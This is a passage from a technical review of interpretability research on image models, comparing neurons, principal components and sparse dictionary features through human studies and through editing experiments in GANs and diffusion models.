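H = (1/k) Σ_l (√p − ‖d_l‖₁ / ‖d_l‖₂) / (√p − 1)

In this formula, p is the number of neurons in the layer, k is the number of dictionary features, and d_l is one of these features. ‖d_l‖₁ is the sum of its entries, and ‖d_l‖₂ is its ordinary length. In a layer with four neurons, the feature (1, 0, 0, 0) aligns with a single neuron and scores 1, while (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.

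The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer with 256 neurons, a feature spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. A typical dictionary feature in both networks is therefore far from matching any single neuron, slightly more so in ResNet50.

This would explain the change in ranking. If ResNet50 spreads each pattern over more neurons, each neuron takes part in more patterns, and the neuron's top photos look more mixed. A dictionary feature gathers the pattern together, making the network's coherence visible. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's earlier results are compatible with this, since the models in their study differed mainly in how many very hard-to-read neurons they had.

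Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet50. This is only indirect evidence, because a rotation of the layer could also lower the score. With only two networks, it is also hard to rule out other differences between them. Whatever the cause, researchers comparing two image generators could rank them differently depending on whether they use neurons or dictionary features.

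### How much the contrast photos give away

In a later paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the same group (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people can do with almost no information about the neuron. In a control experiment, they replaced the strongly activating examples with photos from the exact middle of the neuron's range. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but people were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The contrast photos must have helped them do better than chance.

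This lowers the earlier estimates of how readable neurons are and reverses the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50 is about 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own.

Comparing neurons with dictionary features requires a baseline for each kind of unit, and nobody has measured one for dictionary features. If the contrast photos for dictionary features made the answer easier to guess than those for neurons did, part of the dictionary's lead in the first experiment would be an artefact. However, the lead grew when the researchers matched the contrast photos for category, whereas one would expect it to shrink if it came mostly from those clues.

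The 2026 study then replaced the two-photo test with two other tasks. In the first, participants saw a feature's top photos, with the active areas marked, and had to click where the feature would be active in a new photo. In the second, they described the feature in their own words. The units were SAE features from the last layers of six vision transformers. Typical clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the models, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the most active spot.

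People can clearly make sense of many SAE features, but the researchers didn't test neurons because they considered them too polysemantic, so there are no neuron scores to compare these with. The human study in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (71 people, with three answers to each question) doesn't provide that comparison either, because it tested the paper's similarity score rather than comparing neurons with SAE features.

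In the clicking study, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although these had the lowest clicking score. A researcher's feeling of having understood a unit is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has understood it.

The best predictor of how well people did with a model was how concentrated its features were in small areas of the image (rank correlation 0.91 across the six models). The most readable neurons in FLUX were also active on connected areas. A principal component for overall brightness would score badly in a clicking test however specific it was, because overall brightness has no particular location.

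### Weak activations

Colin and colleagues drew the neuron examples from the 150 most activating of 50,000 photos (the top 0.3 percent), so the test doesn't cover weaker activations.

Bricken and co-workers avoided this problem in a 2023 study of a small language model. According to Colin and colleagues, they took examples from the whole range of each unit's activations and found dictionary features much more interpretable than neurons. The dictionary came from an SAE, so this comparison is more relevant to SAEs than the NMF experiments are. But the study covered only 162 units, and one author rated them all. A single careful rater can be consistent, but other people might not see the same patterns. The two studies have different weaknesses and agree on the direction of the result, which makes it more believable.

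### Tests with principal components

None of the studies above included PCA. An earlier paper, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), compared PCA with NMF and k-means clustering, but did not include neurons. K-means uses the centres of groups of similar activations as its directions. The researchers applied each method to the activations from a single class of images, such as one breed of dog, and extracted ten directions. Participants saw an image with one area highlighted and chose which of five directions the area belonged to. Each direction was illustrated by five example images, and guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

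| Classifier and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday photos | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday photos | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings. The 157 participants were split into nine groups, so each figure comes from fewer than 20 people on average, but the gaps are large. Participants given principal components did not notice how badly they were doing, and on the everyday photos they were about as confident as those given NMF features, or more confident.

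The result is a little surprising because images of a single class share many correlated features, and Elhage and colleagues had suggested that PCA might be legitimate in such cases. Zhang and colleagues think PCA fails because it allows negative values. After a ReLU, a pattern can be present or absent but never negative, so one end of a component may be meaningless.

The highlighting may also have made the PCA examples blurrier than the components themselves. The researchers rescaled each direction's readings so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, and highlighted areas above 0.5. An NMF feature's zero is at the bottom of this scale, so only areas above half its maximum strength are highlighted. But for a principal component with readings from −5 to 5, zero falls on the cutoff, so even slightly positive areas are highlighted. Showing only the strongest areas at each end of a component's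 range would be a fairer test.

People found PCA's directions the hardest to recognise, but PCA best preserved the classifier's original predictions when the researchers rebuilt the activations from a few directions and passed them on to the rest of the classifier. Clustering did worst on this test.

Only one of these studies covers neurons, principal components and SAE features in the same layer, and it used no human judges of its own. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an image-comparison network to score each unit by how similar its five most activating images were. They checked the comparison method against human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. Agreement reached 0.71 for early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was worse for later layers,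 so they studied only an early layer of a ResNet50.

K-means directions scored higher than neurons, principal components, NMF features or SAE features on the test of whether a unit's top images look alike. K-means groups similar activations by design, which probably helps here. K-means directions also outscored neurons in untrained networks. Similarly, SAE features outscored the network's own coordinates in language models with random weights.

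### Human studies of generators

Nobody seems to have asked people to compare neurons with SAE features in an image generator. The existing studies asked people to judge the effect of moving along a direction rather than what activates it.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) trained a set of directions in the space of a GAN's random input vector z so that a second network could easily tell their effects apart. They compared these directions with random ones and with the coordinate axes of z. Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning looked at images generated along each direction and counted it as interpretable if it had the same effect on different images and changed only one thing that was easy to understand.

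In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects, 66 percent of the judgements on coordinate axes were positive, compared with 69 percent for learned directions and 19 percent for random ones. In a generator of faces, the figures were 22 percent for coordinate axes, 30 percent for learned directions and 29 percent for random ones. In a generator of handwritten digits, no coordinate axis passed, while learned directions got 47 percent. Single coordinates can therefore be rated nearly as highly as learned directions in one GAN and fail completely in another. However, these are coordinates of the generator's input, not neurons inside it.

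Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on diffusion models in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*. Sixteen assessors gave positive marks in 28 percent of cases for faces and up to 52 percent for digits. The researchers had to leave out random directions and coordinate axes, because moving along them produced images unlike anything the model normally makes. This makes them less practical for editing, but it doesn't show whether a single coordinate of h-space responds to one thing.

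*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) includes principal components. Twenty people ranked four methods of editing faces from StyleGAN2, including GANSpace, which is based on PCA. They judged whether each edit made the intended change, such as baldness, convincingly and kept the rest of the face the same. These criteria are close to the definition of specificity for an intervention. But the comparison used only seven directions that researchers had already found to be interpretable, and a ranking of each method's best directions can't show how many of its other directions are good.

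## Editing GAN images with single channels and with principal components

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers learned to edit a GAN's images by changing numbers inside the generator. Some changed single channels, others moved along principal components, and in 2020 one group compared the two methods in the same generator. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most uses, although *DragGANSpace* (2025) still used PCA to control a GAN. The older work remains the most direct test of neurons against principal components in an image generator, but it doesn't include SAEs.

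### Matching channels to objects

In GAN Dissection, Bau and colleagues treated each channel as a map of where something appears in the picture. They studied Progressive GANs, each trained on photos of one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. They labelled a channel in four steps:

1. Generate many images, record the channel's map for each one, and enlarge the map to the size of the image.
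2. Apply a cutoff, so that the channel is either on or off at each pixel.
3. Run a separate segmentation network on the same images. It marks which pixels belong to each of 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. (Bau and colleagues also counted the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as parts.)
4. Compare the channel's map with every label, and give the channel the label that fits best.

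The measure of fit is intersection over union:

IoU = area where the channel is on and the object is present / area where at least one of these is true

IoU combines specificity and sensitivity, measured here over pixels:

1/IoU = 1/specificity + 1/sensitivity − 1

One channel in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. If its specificity and sensitivity are equal, both are about 0.51, so about half of the area where the channel is on shows something other than a table. Some of that mismatch occurs because the channel's grid is much coarser than the image. The tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, and Bau and colleagues saw no obvious similarity between them other than being tables.

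A channel counted as matched if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy above 0.75. This is a low bar. For an object that covers a tenth of the image, a map that covers a random tenth would have an IoU of 0.053. Few channels seem to pass by luck, though, judging by the first layer of a living-room generator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, counted the matches in four of its layers:

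| Layer | Channels | Match an object | Match a part | Match a material | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 510 |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 267 |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 140 |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 90 |

In the first layer, one step from the random input, almost no channels match anything. Channels that match objects and their parts appear in the middle layers, and the matches in the late layers are mostly to materials, edges and colours. Even in layer 4, just over half of the channels match nothing.

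Some of those channels may still be interpretable to people. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the image areas where each of the 512 channels in layer 4 of a living-room generator was most active, and collected five to nine answers per channel. For 201 channels, at least half of the answers used the same word. The segmentation network had no confident label for 47 of those 201 channels. One of the 47 was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the network has no category.

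People called one channel a sofa channel after seeing its top 20 images, but across 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings. Its strongest activations were a poor guide to the rest, as with the apostrophe coordinate in Cunningham and colleagues' language model.

A channel can also lack sensitivity, staying inactive when the generator draws the object the channel is associated with. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used one window channel of a kitchen generator to predict whether an image would contain a large window. The prediction was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The generator often drew large windows without activating the channel, presumably because other channels can produce windows too.

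### Switching channels off and on

To find out whether channels cause what they match, Bau and colleagues changed them while the generator ran. Switching a set of channels off means setting them to zero. Switching them on means setting them to a constant, the average value they have where the object is present. The average causal effect of the set on an object is

ACE = (average area of the object with the channels on) − (average area with the channels off)

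divided by the object's usual area, so that rare and common objects are comparable.

Objects tended to depend on more than one channel, so the researchers searched for effective sets of channels. They gave each channel a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase the ACE while keeping them small, and took the 20 channels with the largest weights. The unit in most of these experiments is therefore a group of 20 channels, about 4 percent of the layer, rather than a single neuron.

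In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 channels of a church generator that best matched trees and switched them off. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings looked unchanged, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is good evidence that the channels help to make trees, although nearly half of the tree area remained. The study measured only the change in trees and judged by eye that everything else stayed the same.

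How much Bau and colleagues could remove with a set of 20 channels also depended on the object and the scene. In a conference-room generator, they could remove most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues guess that the GAN has learned that some objects are essential to a scene, as chairs are to a conference room.

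Switching channels on gave even less consistent results. The same 20 door channels, set to the same values, produced doors of different sizes, angles and styles to suit each building. The channels worked especially well where there was already a window. On a tree or in the sky, they produced no door, because later layers suppressed the change. The label "door channel" is therefore accurate only in some places, such as on a wall.

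The only comparison with randomly chosen channels comes from an experiment on repairing flawed images. Bau and colleagues looked at the top ten images for each channel in one layer and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 channels whose images had visible flaws. They then generated images that strongly activated these channels and measured the FID, the distance between generated and real images.

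| | FID (lower is better) | People who preferred the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | |
| 20 flawed channels off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random channels off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Removing 20 random channels made no difference, so the improvement depended on which channels were removed. But those channels may also contribute to parts of the image that have no flaws. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), switching off more and more such channels shrank a stain in a church picture but also degraded the trees and the church.

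### Principal components in GANSpace

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used PCA instead of single channels, mostly on a newer GAN called StyleGAN. StyleGAN first passes its random vector z through eight fully connected layers to get a 512-entry vector, w. The space of these vectors is called W. Every layer of the image generator then receives w. Because w has no spatial positions, one vector controls the whole image.

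The method samples a million random vectors, computes w for each, and runs PCA on the results, which takes about two minutes. To edit an image, it adds a multiple of a principal component to the image's w.

BigGAN has no W. For this model, Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the activations of the first linear layer and then looked for matching directions in the input. If x_jk is the reading of component k on sample j, the matching input direction u_k is the one that minimises

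Σ_j ‖x_jk u_k − z_j‖²

An edit then moves z along u_k, so edits in BigGAN follow an input direction that tracks the component rather than the component itself.

In every model the researchers examined, only the first 20 or so principal components made large changes to layout and viewpoint. Later ones changed appearance, background and detail. In StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85 percent of the variance and were enough to describe a face's overall appearance. The other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone.

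*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* attributes this limit to PCA's orthogonal components, since the meaningful directions in W need not be perpendicular. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the last 412 components together account for only 15 percent of the variance, so moving a typical distance along one of them can't change the image much.

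Several of the leading components changed more than one attribute. The first controlled gender fairly cleanly, but the second both turned the head and changed the apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues separated these effects by giving the changed w to only some of the generator's layers and the original w to the rest. When they limited the change to the first three layers, the second component gave a fairly pure head rotation. The fifth component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but when limited to layers 5 to 17 (counting from 0), it changed mainly the lighting.

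Applying a principal component to only some layers works well, but the unit that gives a clean edit is then the component together with its range of layers. A StyleGAN2 with 18 layers has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components give nearly 88,000 combinations. Härkönen and colleagues found the good ones by trying sliders by hand, and didn't report how many they tried. Their examples show that some of these combinations are specific, but don't show that a typical one is.

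### Components against random directions

To check whether PCA adds anything, Härkönen and colleagues compared it with random directions in a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. When they held the first eight PCA coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same, while its appearance and the background varied. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the appearance mostly stayed the same. They repeated the test with eight random directions. Fixing those left almost everything free to change, and randomising only those changed almost nothing.

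Variance alone explains part of this result. Eight random directions out of 512 hold about 1.6 percent of the variance on average, so randomising them was bound to have little effect. But variance doesn't explain why the leading components affect pose and not appearance. The separation was less clean in some datasets of carefully aligned images, where randomising the first few components changed identity as well as pose.

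The PCA coordinates were also nearly independent. The mutual information between any two was at most 0.3 bits, compared with about 7 to 9 bits of information in each. Their distributions had a single peak and looked close to Gaussian. PCA should work on such data, but sparse features could still be present, because a sum of many sparse features also looks roughly Gaussian along most directions.

Some side effects remained even when edits were restricted to certain layers. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it look more like a family car put it in woods or on a city street. Turning a dog often opened its mouth. An edit for wrinkles aged adults but barely affected children, and one for lipstick had little or no effect on men. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that the GAN learned these links from its training photos. If so, even a perfectly chosen unit might show them.

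In BigGAN, the early principal components had the same effect on every class tested (one always changed the zoom), but later ones did not. A direction that made pictures bluer could make one class look wintry and another look like night, so "bluer" would be a safer label than "winter" or "night".

### Style channels

StyleGAN2 does not use w directly in its convolutions. Each layer first computes a list of style parameters from it:

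s = A w + b

where the matrix A and the offset b are specific to the layer. There is one style parameter for each channel, and it scales the weights that the convolution applies to that channel. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call these parameters style channels, and the space of all of them StyleSpace, or S.

A style channel is closely related to a neuron. In GAN Dissection, a neuron is a map with a different value at each position, usually taken after a nonlinearity. A style channel is a single number that scales one such map across the whole image, with no nonlinearity after A. If the map mostly covers hair, changing the style channel should mostly affect hair.

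A generator for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 control feature maps and 3,040 control the conversion to red, green and blue. All of them are computed from the same 512 numbers, so they can't vary independently in a normal image. Changing one alone generally creates a combination that the generator never produces by itself. The style channels resemble an SAE's dictionary in that there are nearly 18 times as many of them as components of W, but nothing makes them sparse.

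Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect one region of the image. For 1,000 generated faces, they computed how strongly each pixel would respond to a small change in each channel, and compared the most responsive area with regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region was the best match in most images, and at least twice as often as the second most frequent region.

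| Generator | Channels that control feature maps | Locally active |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) |

The 3,040 colour channels changed colours across the image, and none was locally active. In the face model, over half of the locally active channels controlled clothes or hair.

A channel that affects only one region could still change several things within it. In the examples, however, separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. Wu and colleagues inspected the ten most localised channels for each region and judged all ten meaningful for eyebrows, nine for hair and four for ears. They call these judgements subjective.

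### Disentanglement and completeness

Wu and colleagues compared whole spaces using two scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. Disentanglement is high if each dimension carries information about only one attribute, and completeness is high if only one dimension carries information about each attribute. Disentanglement is close to monosemanticity, but a space can have it without completeness, since a concept may be spread over many dimensions that each respond to nothing else.

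Both start from a table of importances. One trains a model to predict each attribute from all the dimensions, and R_ij records how much dimension i contributes to predicting attribute j. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sets out, each score is then one minus an entropy. For K attributes and n dimensions,

D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_K p_ij, with p_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

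C_j = 1 + Σ_i q_ij log_n q_ij, with q_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_kj

The overall disentanglement is an average of the D_i weighted toward the more important dimensions, and the overall completeness is the average of the C_j. D_i is 1 for a dimension that matters for only one attribute and 0 for a dimension that matters equally for all of them.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 classifiers on them, for attributes such as smiling, grey hair and lipstick. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common.

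| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (the random input) | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| S (style channels) | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Disentanglement scores are hard to interpret. If 70 percent of a dimension's importance goes to one attribute and the rest is spread evenly over the other 30 attributes, its disentanglement is 0.52, close to the average for W. If 86 percent goes to one attribute, the score is 0.74, close to the average for S. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the score because a dimension that captures one factor well and all others equally poorly should score highly but may not.

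Completeness is also higher in a larger space for the same spread, because the logarithm's base is the number of dimensions. An attribute spread evenly over five dimensions scores 0.74 in W and 0.82 in S. This explains only part of the gap between the scores of 0.57 in W and 0.87 in S, which are equivalent to an even spread over about 15 dimensions and about three, respectively.

A second comparison used W+, a space about the same size as S. It allows a separate w for each layer and has 9,216 dimensions. On a different set of images with 25 attributes, S scored 0.63 and 0.81, and W+ scored 0.54 and 0.64. S still did better, but its lead in disentanglement was less than half its lead over W.

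These scores are for the raw coordinates of W. Wu and colleagues didn't rotate W with PCA before scoring it, so the table is evidence about whether style channels are more specific than those coordinates, and it supports that they are. It isn't evidence about GANSpace, which uses principal components.

### Attributes with a single channel

Next, Wu and colleagues tried to find one channel for each of 26 facial attributes. For each attribute, they collected 1,000 images that clearly showed it and ranked the channels by how far and how consistently their values differed from the average over all images. They then tested the top 30 channels by hand. For 16 attributes, at least one of these channels controlled the attribute, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did. Between 10 and 30 example images were usually enough to find a good channel.

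Some of the 16 attributes share channels. Black hair and blond hair have the same top channel, presumably with one color at each end, and bangs share three channels with a receding hairline. The list includes the earring channel, although Wu and colleagues note that it is entangled with gender.

The search found no clean channel for the other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Most of these attributes overlap with others. High cheekbones go with smiling, for example, and looking young depends on wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, which have their own channels. The lack of a channel for "young" could therefore mean that the channels are more specific than the label. The search also missed channels for arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, which the test for locally active channels found.

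*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) found more editable attributes by changing several channels together. It also identified the same lipstick channel as Wu and colleagues, channel 45 in layer 15, which suggests that this label doesn't depend on one group's method.

### The direct comparison

For the test against GANSpace, Wu and colleagues needed to measure side effects, and they introduced Attribute Dependency (AD) to do so. One edits an image towards a target attribute t until the classifier's raw score for t has changed by a set amount. Then one checks how much the scores for all other attributes have changed:

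mean AD = average over images of (1/k) Σ_{i≠t} Δl_i / σ_i

Here Δl_i is the size of the change in the score for attribute i, σ_i is the usual spread of that score, and k is the number of other attributes. A second version, max AD, takes the largest change instead of the average.

Wu and colleagues searched for the strength at which each method changed the target by the same set amount, so that a weak edit wouldn't look specific just because it changes little. The later test of SAE features by Xu and colleagues didn't match the edits this way. Wu and colleagues also used the same 3,000 images for every method and measured the classifiers' noise on unedited images.

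The test covered gender, grey hair and lipstick. Besides GANSpace, it included *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a method that uses thousands of labelled images to find a direction in W for each attribute. Single style channels had the lowest mean AD for all three attributes at every strength, and the lowest max AD as well. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network. The GANSpace direction for lipstick lightened the face, and the one for grey hair made the rest of the face look older.

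This is the clearest result favouring single channels over principal components in an image generator, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Three attributes are a very small sample, and not a random one. Wu and colleagues chose them because all three methods had a direction for each. Each attribute also has its own style channel, so the comparison left out the ten attributes without one, such as "young".

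The channels were also chosen with more help than the principal components. Wu and colleagues used classifiers to collect the example images they needed to find the right channels, and later measured side effects with classifiers from the same set. Härkönen and colleagues had picked their directions by eye, without labels. Ranking all 88,000 combinations of component and layer range with the same example images might have turned up a cleaner lipstick direction.

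A classifier's score for one attribute can also depend on other attributes. For instance, the lipstick classifier could fail to recognise lipstick on a man. Wu and colleagues therefore used changes in the score rather than its absolute level. This helps, but AD may still include some classifier errors as side effects of the edit. This should affect all methods, though not necessarily equally.

### Later comparisons

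Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, partly answered the objection about labels. They selected style channels without labelled examples, by grouping channels with similar effects and picking strong ones from different groups. Then they showed 25 people the top ten edits from each of three methods. The third method, SeFa, takes its directions from the generator's weights. People rated the edits from 1 to 5:

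| | Style channels | SeFa | GANSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How disentangled? | 4.32 | 2.91 | 2.46 |
| How meaningful? | 4.20 | 3.26 | 3.45 |

The gap is large, and larger for disentanglement than for meaning, as one would expect if each component changed several recognisable things at once. But the comparison was unfavourable to PCA. Simsar and colleagues tried several layer ranges for SeFa and kept the best, while they ran GANSpace with its default settings. Its first ten components make the biggest changes, and Härkönen and colleagues had already shown that some of them need a restricted range of layers. Simsar and colleagues also don't report matching the size of the edits.

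*SC2GAN* (2023) reports a less one-sided comparison of GANSpace and StyleSpace. Both showed little entanglement when editing gender, age, glasses, lipstick and beards, but they could hardly change broad attributes. The StyleSpace edit failed to make a face more feminine, and the GANSpace edit could not make it older. A disentangled channel or principal component may therefore be too weak to be useful for editing broad attributes.

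### How the architecture may favour channels

Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of style channels to their position in the network. A change to w passes through the matrix A of every layer and alters thousands of style parameters. Even a GANSpace edit limited to one layer typically alters all the channels of that layer, whereas a single style channel affects only one feature map. If many feature maps in the middle layers already specialise in objects and parts, as Bau and colleagues found in the earlier Progressive GANs, a control that reaches only one map can more easily change one object or part without changing others.

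*Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (2021) supports this explanation with an edit of hair colour. Limiting the edit to one layer's style parameters lowered the mean AD, and limiting it to a single channel lowered it further. Some of the benefit therefore comes from changing fewer style parameters, regardless of the edit's direction.

The comparison with GANSpace thus mixes the difference between a channel and a component with the difference between a late, narrow point of control and an early, broad one. Running PCA on the style parameters or feature maps of a single layer, then comparing the components with that layer's own channels, would separate the two. Härkönen and colleagues tried PCA on StyleGAN's feature maps, but they carried the directions back to W before editing and found them less useful than components computed directly in W. They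 didn't compare these directions with channels.

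## Editing diffusion models along principal components

GANSpace could edit a whole image by changing one vector, w. A diffusion model has no equivalent vector, and editing its noisy images directly tends to distort the picture. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that editing the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck works better, and named these activations h-space. Other researchers have since applied PCA and SAEs to h-space, but have not compared the two methods directly.

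### Why the same shift works on different images

Kwon and colleagues learned a separate vector, Δh, for each attribute, such as smiling. They added Δh to the bottleneck activation and adjusted it until the image's CLIP embedding moved in the same direction as the text embedding does from "face" to "smiling face". A penalty discouraged other changes.

A shift learned on one face also made other faces smile. Averaging the shifts for 20 faces gave almost the same result, and so did using a single shift for every edited step. Scaling the shift changed the strength of the smile, and reversing it had the opposite effect, although training had never used negative shifts. When Kwon and colleagues learned a shift in the predicted noise instead, it distorted other faces.

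The shape of the U-Net accounts for part of this. Skip connections carry fine detail from the early layers straight to the late ones, so the bottleneck doesn't need to hold it. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated portraits. This swapped high-level content such as gender but not the backgrounds. The alignment of the photos probably helps too, because the mouth is always in about the same cells of the bottleneck's grid, so a shift that changes those cells suits every face.

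How the shift enters the image also matters. Leaving out any fresh noise, each denoising step computes

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

where P_t is the current estimate of the clean image and D_t adds back some of the predicted noise. If an edit changes the predicted noise by Δε, then x_{t−1} changes by

(√(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · √(ᾱ_{t−1} / ᾱ_t)) · Δε

The part before the minus sign comes from D_t and the part after it from P_t, and they nearly cancel. If ᾱ rises from 0.5 to 0.505 in one step, the factor is about −0.007, compared with −0.71 when only P_t changes. Kwon and colleagues therefore applied their shifts to P_t alone, a method they call Asyrp. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) also reports that changing both terms has a negligible effect. Haas and colleagues changed both and got very similar edits by adjusting the strength of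 the shift. These findings are compatible, because small changes add up over many steps and a stronger shift can compensate for the remaining difference.

### PCA at every denoising step

Haas and colleagues applied the idea behind GANSpace to h-space, mainly in a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits. Its bottleneck is an 8-by-8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers per step. Their method has four steps:

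1. Generate many random images and save the bottleneck activation at every denoising step.
2. For each denoising step, flatten the grid into one long vector and run PCA across the images.
3. Join the j-th components from all the denoising steps into one editing direction.
4. Generate an image again, adding a multiple of the matching part of this direction at each step.

The unit here is a sequence of components, one from each denoising step, and PCA does not guarantee that they correspond to one another. Two components with nearly equal variances can swap order between steps, and the sign of each is arbitrary. The leading components probably stay in order because activations at neighbouring steps are similar. Later components tend to have closer variances, so linking them across steps is riskier.

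Many of the components had a clear meaning. Haas and colleagues show examples for pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and at larger scales they quickly degraded the image.

This control is weaker than it looks. If the first component holds 5 percent of the variance in a space of 32,768 dimensions, the activations vary about 40 times as far along it as along an average direction. A shift of ordinary size for the component is therefore very large for a random direction, and the later layers would probably either ignore it or produce a damaged picture. The control shows that PCA finds directions in which the activations vary, but not that components are better than other sensible choices, such as single channels of the bottleneck.

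Kwon and colleagues found random shifts less harmful. Even shifts three times the size of a smile shift produced realistic pictures with varied changes, possibly because the team edited only the early steps, so the remaining steps could correct any flaws. But h-space does contain destructive directions. When Zhang and colleagues first tried to learn directions there, training produced shifts that turned every handwritten digit into the same meaningless pattern. They had to add a discriminator, as in a GAN, to keep the images realistic.

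The portraits show that some components are specific enough for one recognisable change to dominate the picture. Haas and colleagues chose which components to show, so we can't tell from the examples how typical these components are. They also didn't measure the components' side effects, whereas Wu and colleagues used Attribute Dependency to measure side effects in StyleGAN2. A head that turns while the face seems to stay the same is fairly convincing evidence of specificity, but a slight change in age or identity is easy to miss by eye.

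They did measure side effects for another set of directions, which they found with labels. Each was the average difference between activations for images with and without an attribute. They edited 100 portraits at a time and used CLIP to score the results. The direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32, but the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. To separate two directions, they removed from one its projection onto the other:

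v_1 − (v_1 · v_2 / ‖v_2‖²) v_2

Once the glasses direction was at right angles to the directions for all the other attributes, moving along it changed the glasses score by 0.38, age by 0.13 and gender by 0.07, but its effect on the hat score rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Directions at right angles can therefore still have overlapping effects, and so can principal components, which are always at right angles to each other.

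### Directions of greatest variance and greatest effect

Nearly all the components changed the whole face. Haas and colleagues observed only one, smiling, whose effect stayed in one region, and they found none that closed the eyes.

PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, and an attribute that changes only a small part of the image usually produces little. Suppose that turning the head changes all 64 cells of the grid by one unit, while closing the eyes changes only two cells. Those two would have to change by nearly six units each to produce the same variance. Rare attributes also produce less variance, because the variance from an attribute that is either present or absent is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency. If 2 percent of people have their eyes closed, this is about 0.02. If half of them smile, it is 0.25, so PCA can find smiles even though they are local.

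To find other local edits, Haas and colleagues looked for directions that change the output most. The Jacobian J is the table of how strongly each number in the predicted noise responds to each number in the bottleneck. Where PCA maximises the variance along a unit vector v, this method maximises

‖J v‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v

The solutions are the leading singular vectors of J. For the portrait model, J has more than six billion entries, so Haas and colleagues never computed it in full. They started from random vectors and repeatedly multiplied them by JᵀJ using automatic differentiation, keeping them orthogonal. To target a region, they set the predicted noise outside it to zero before this calculation.

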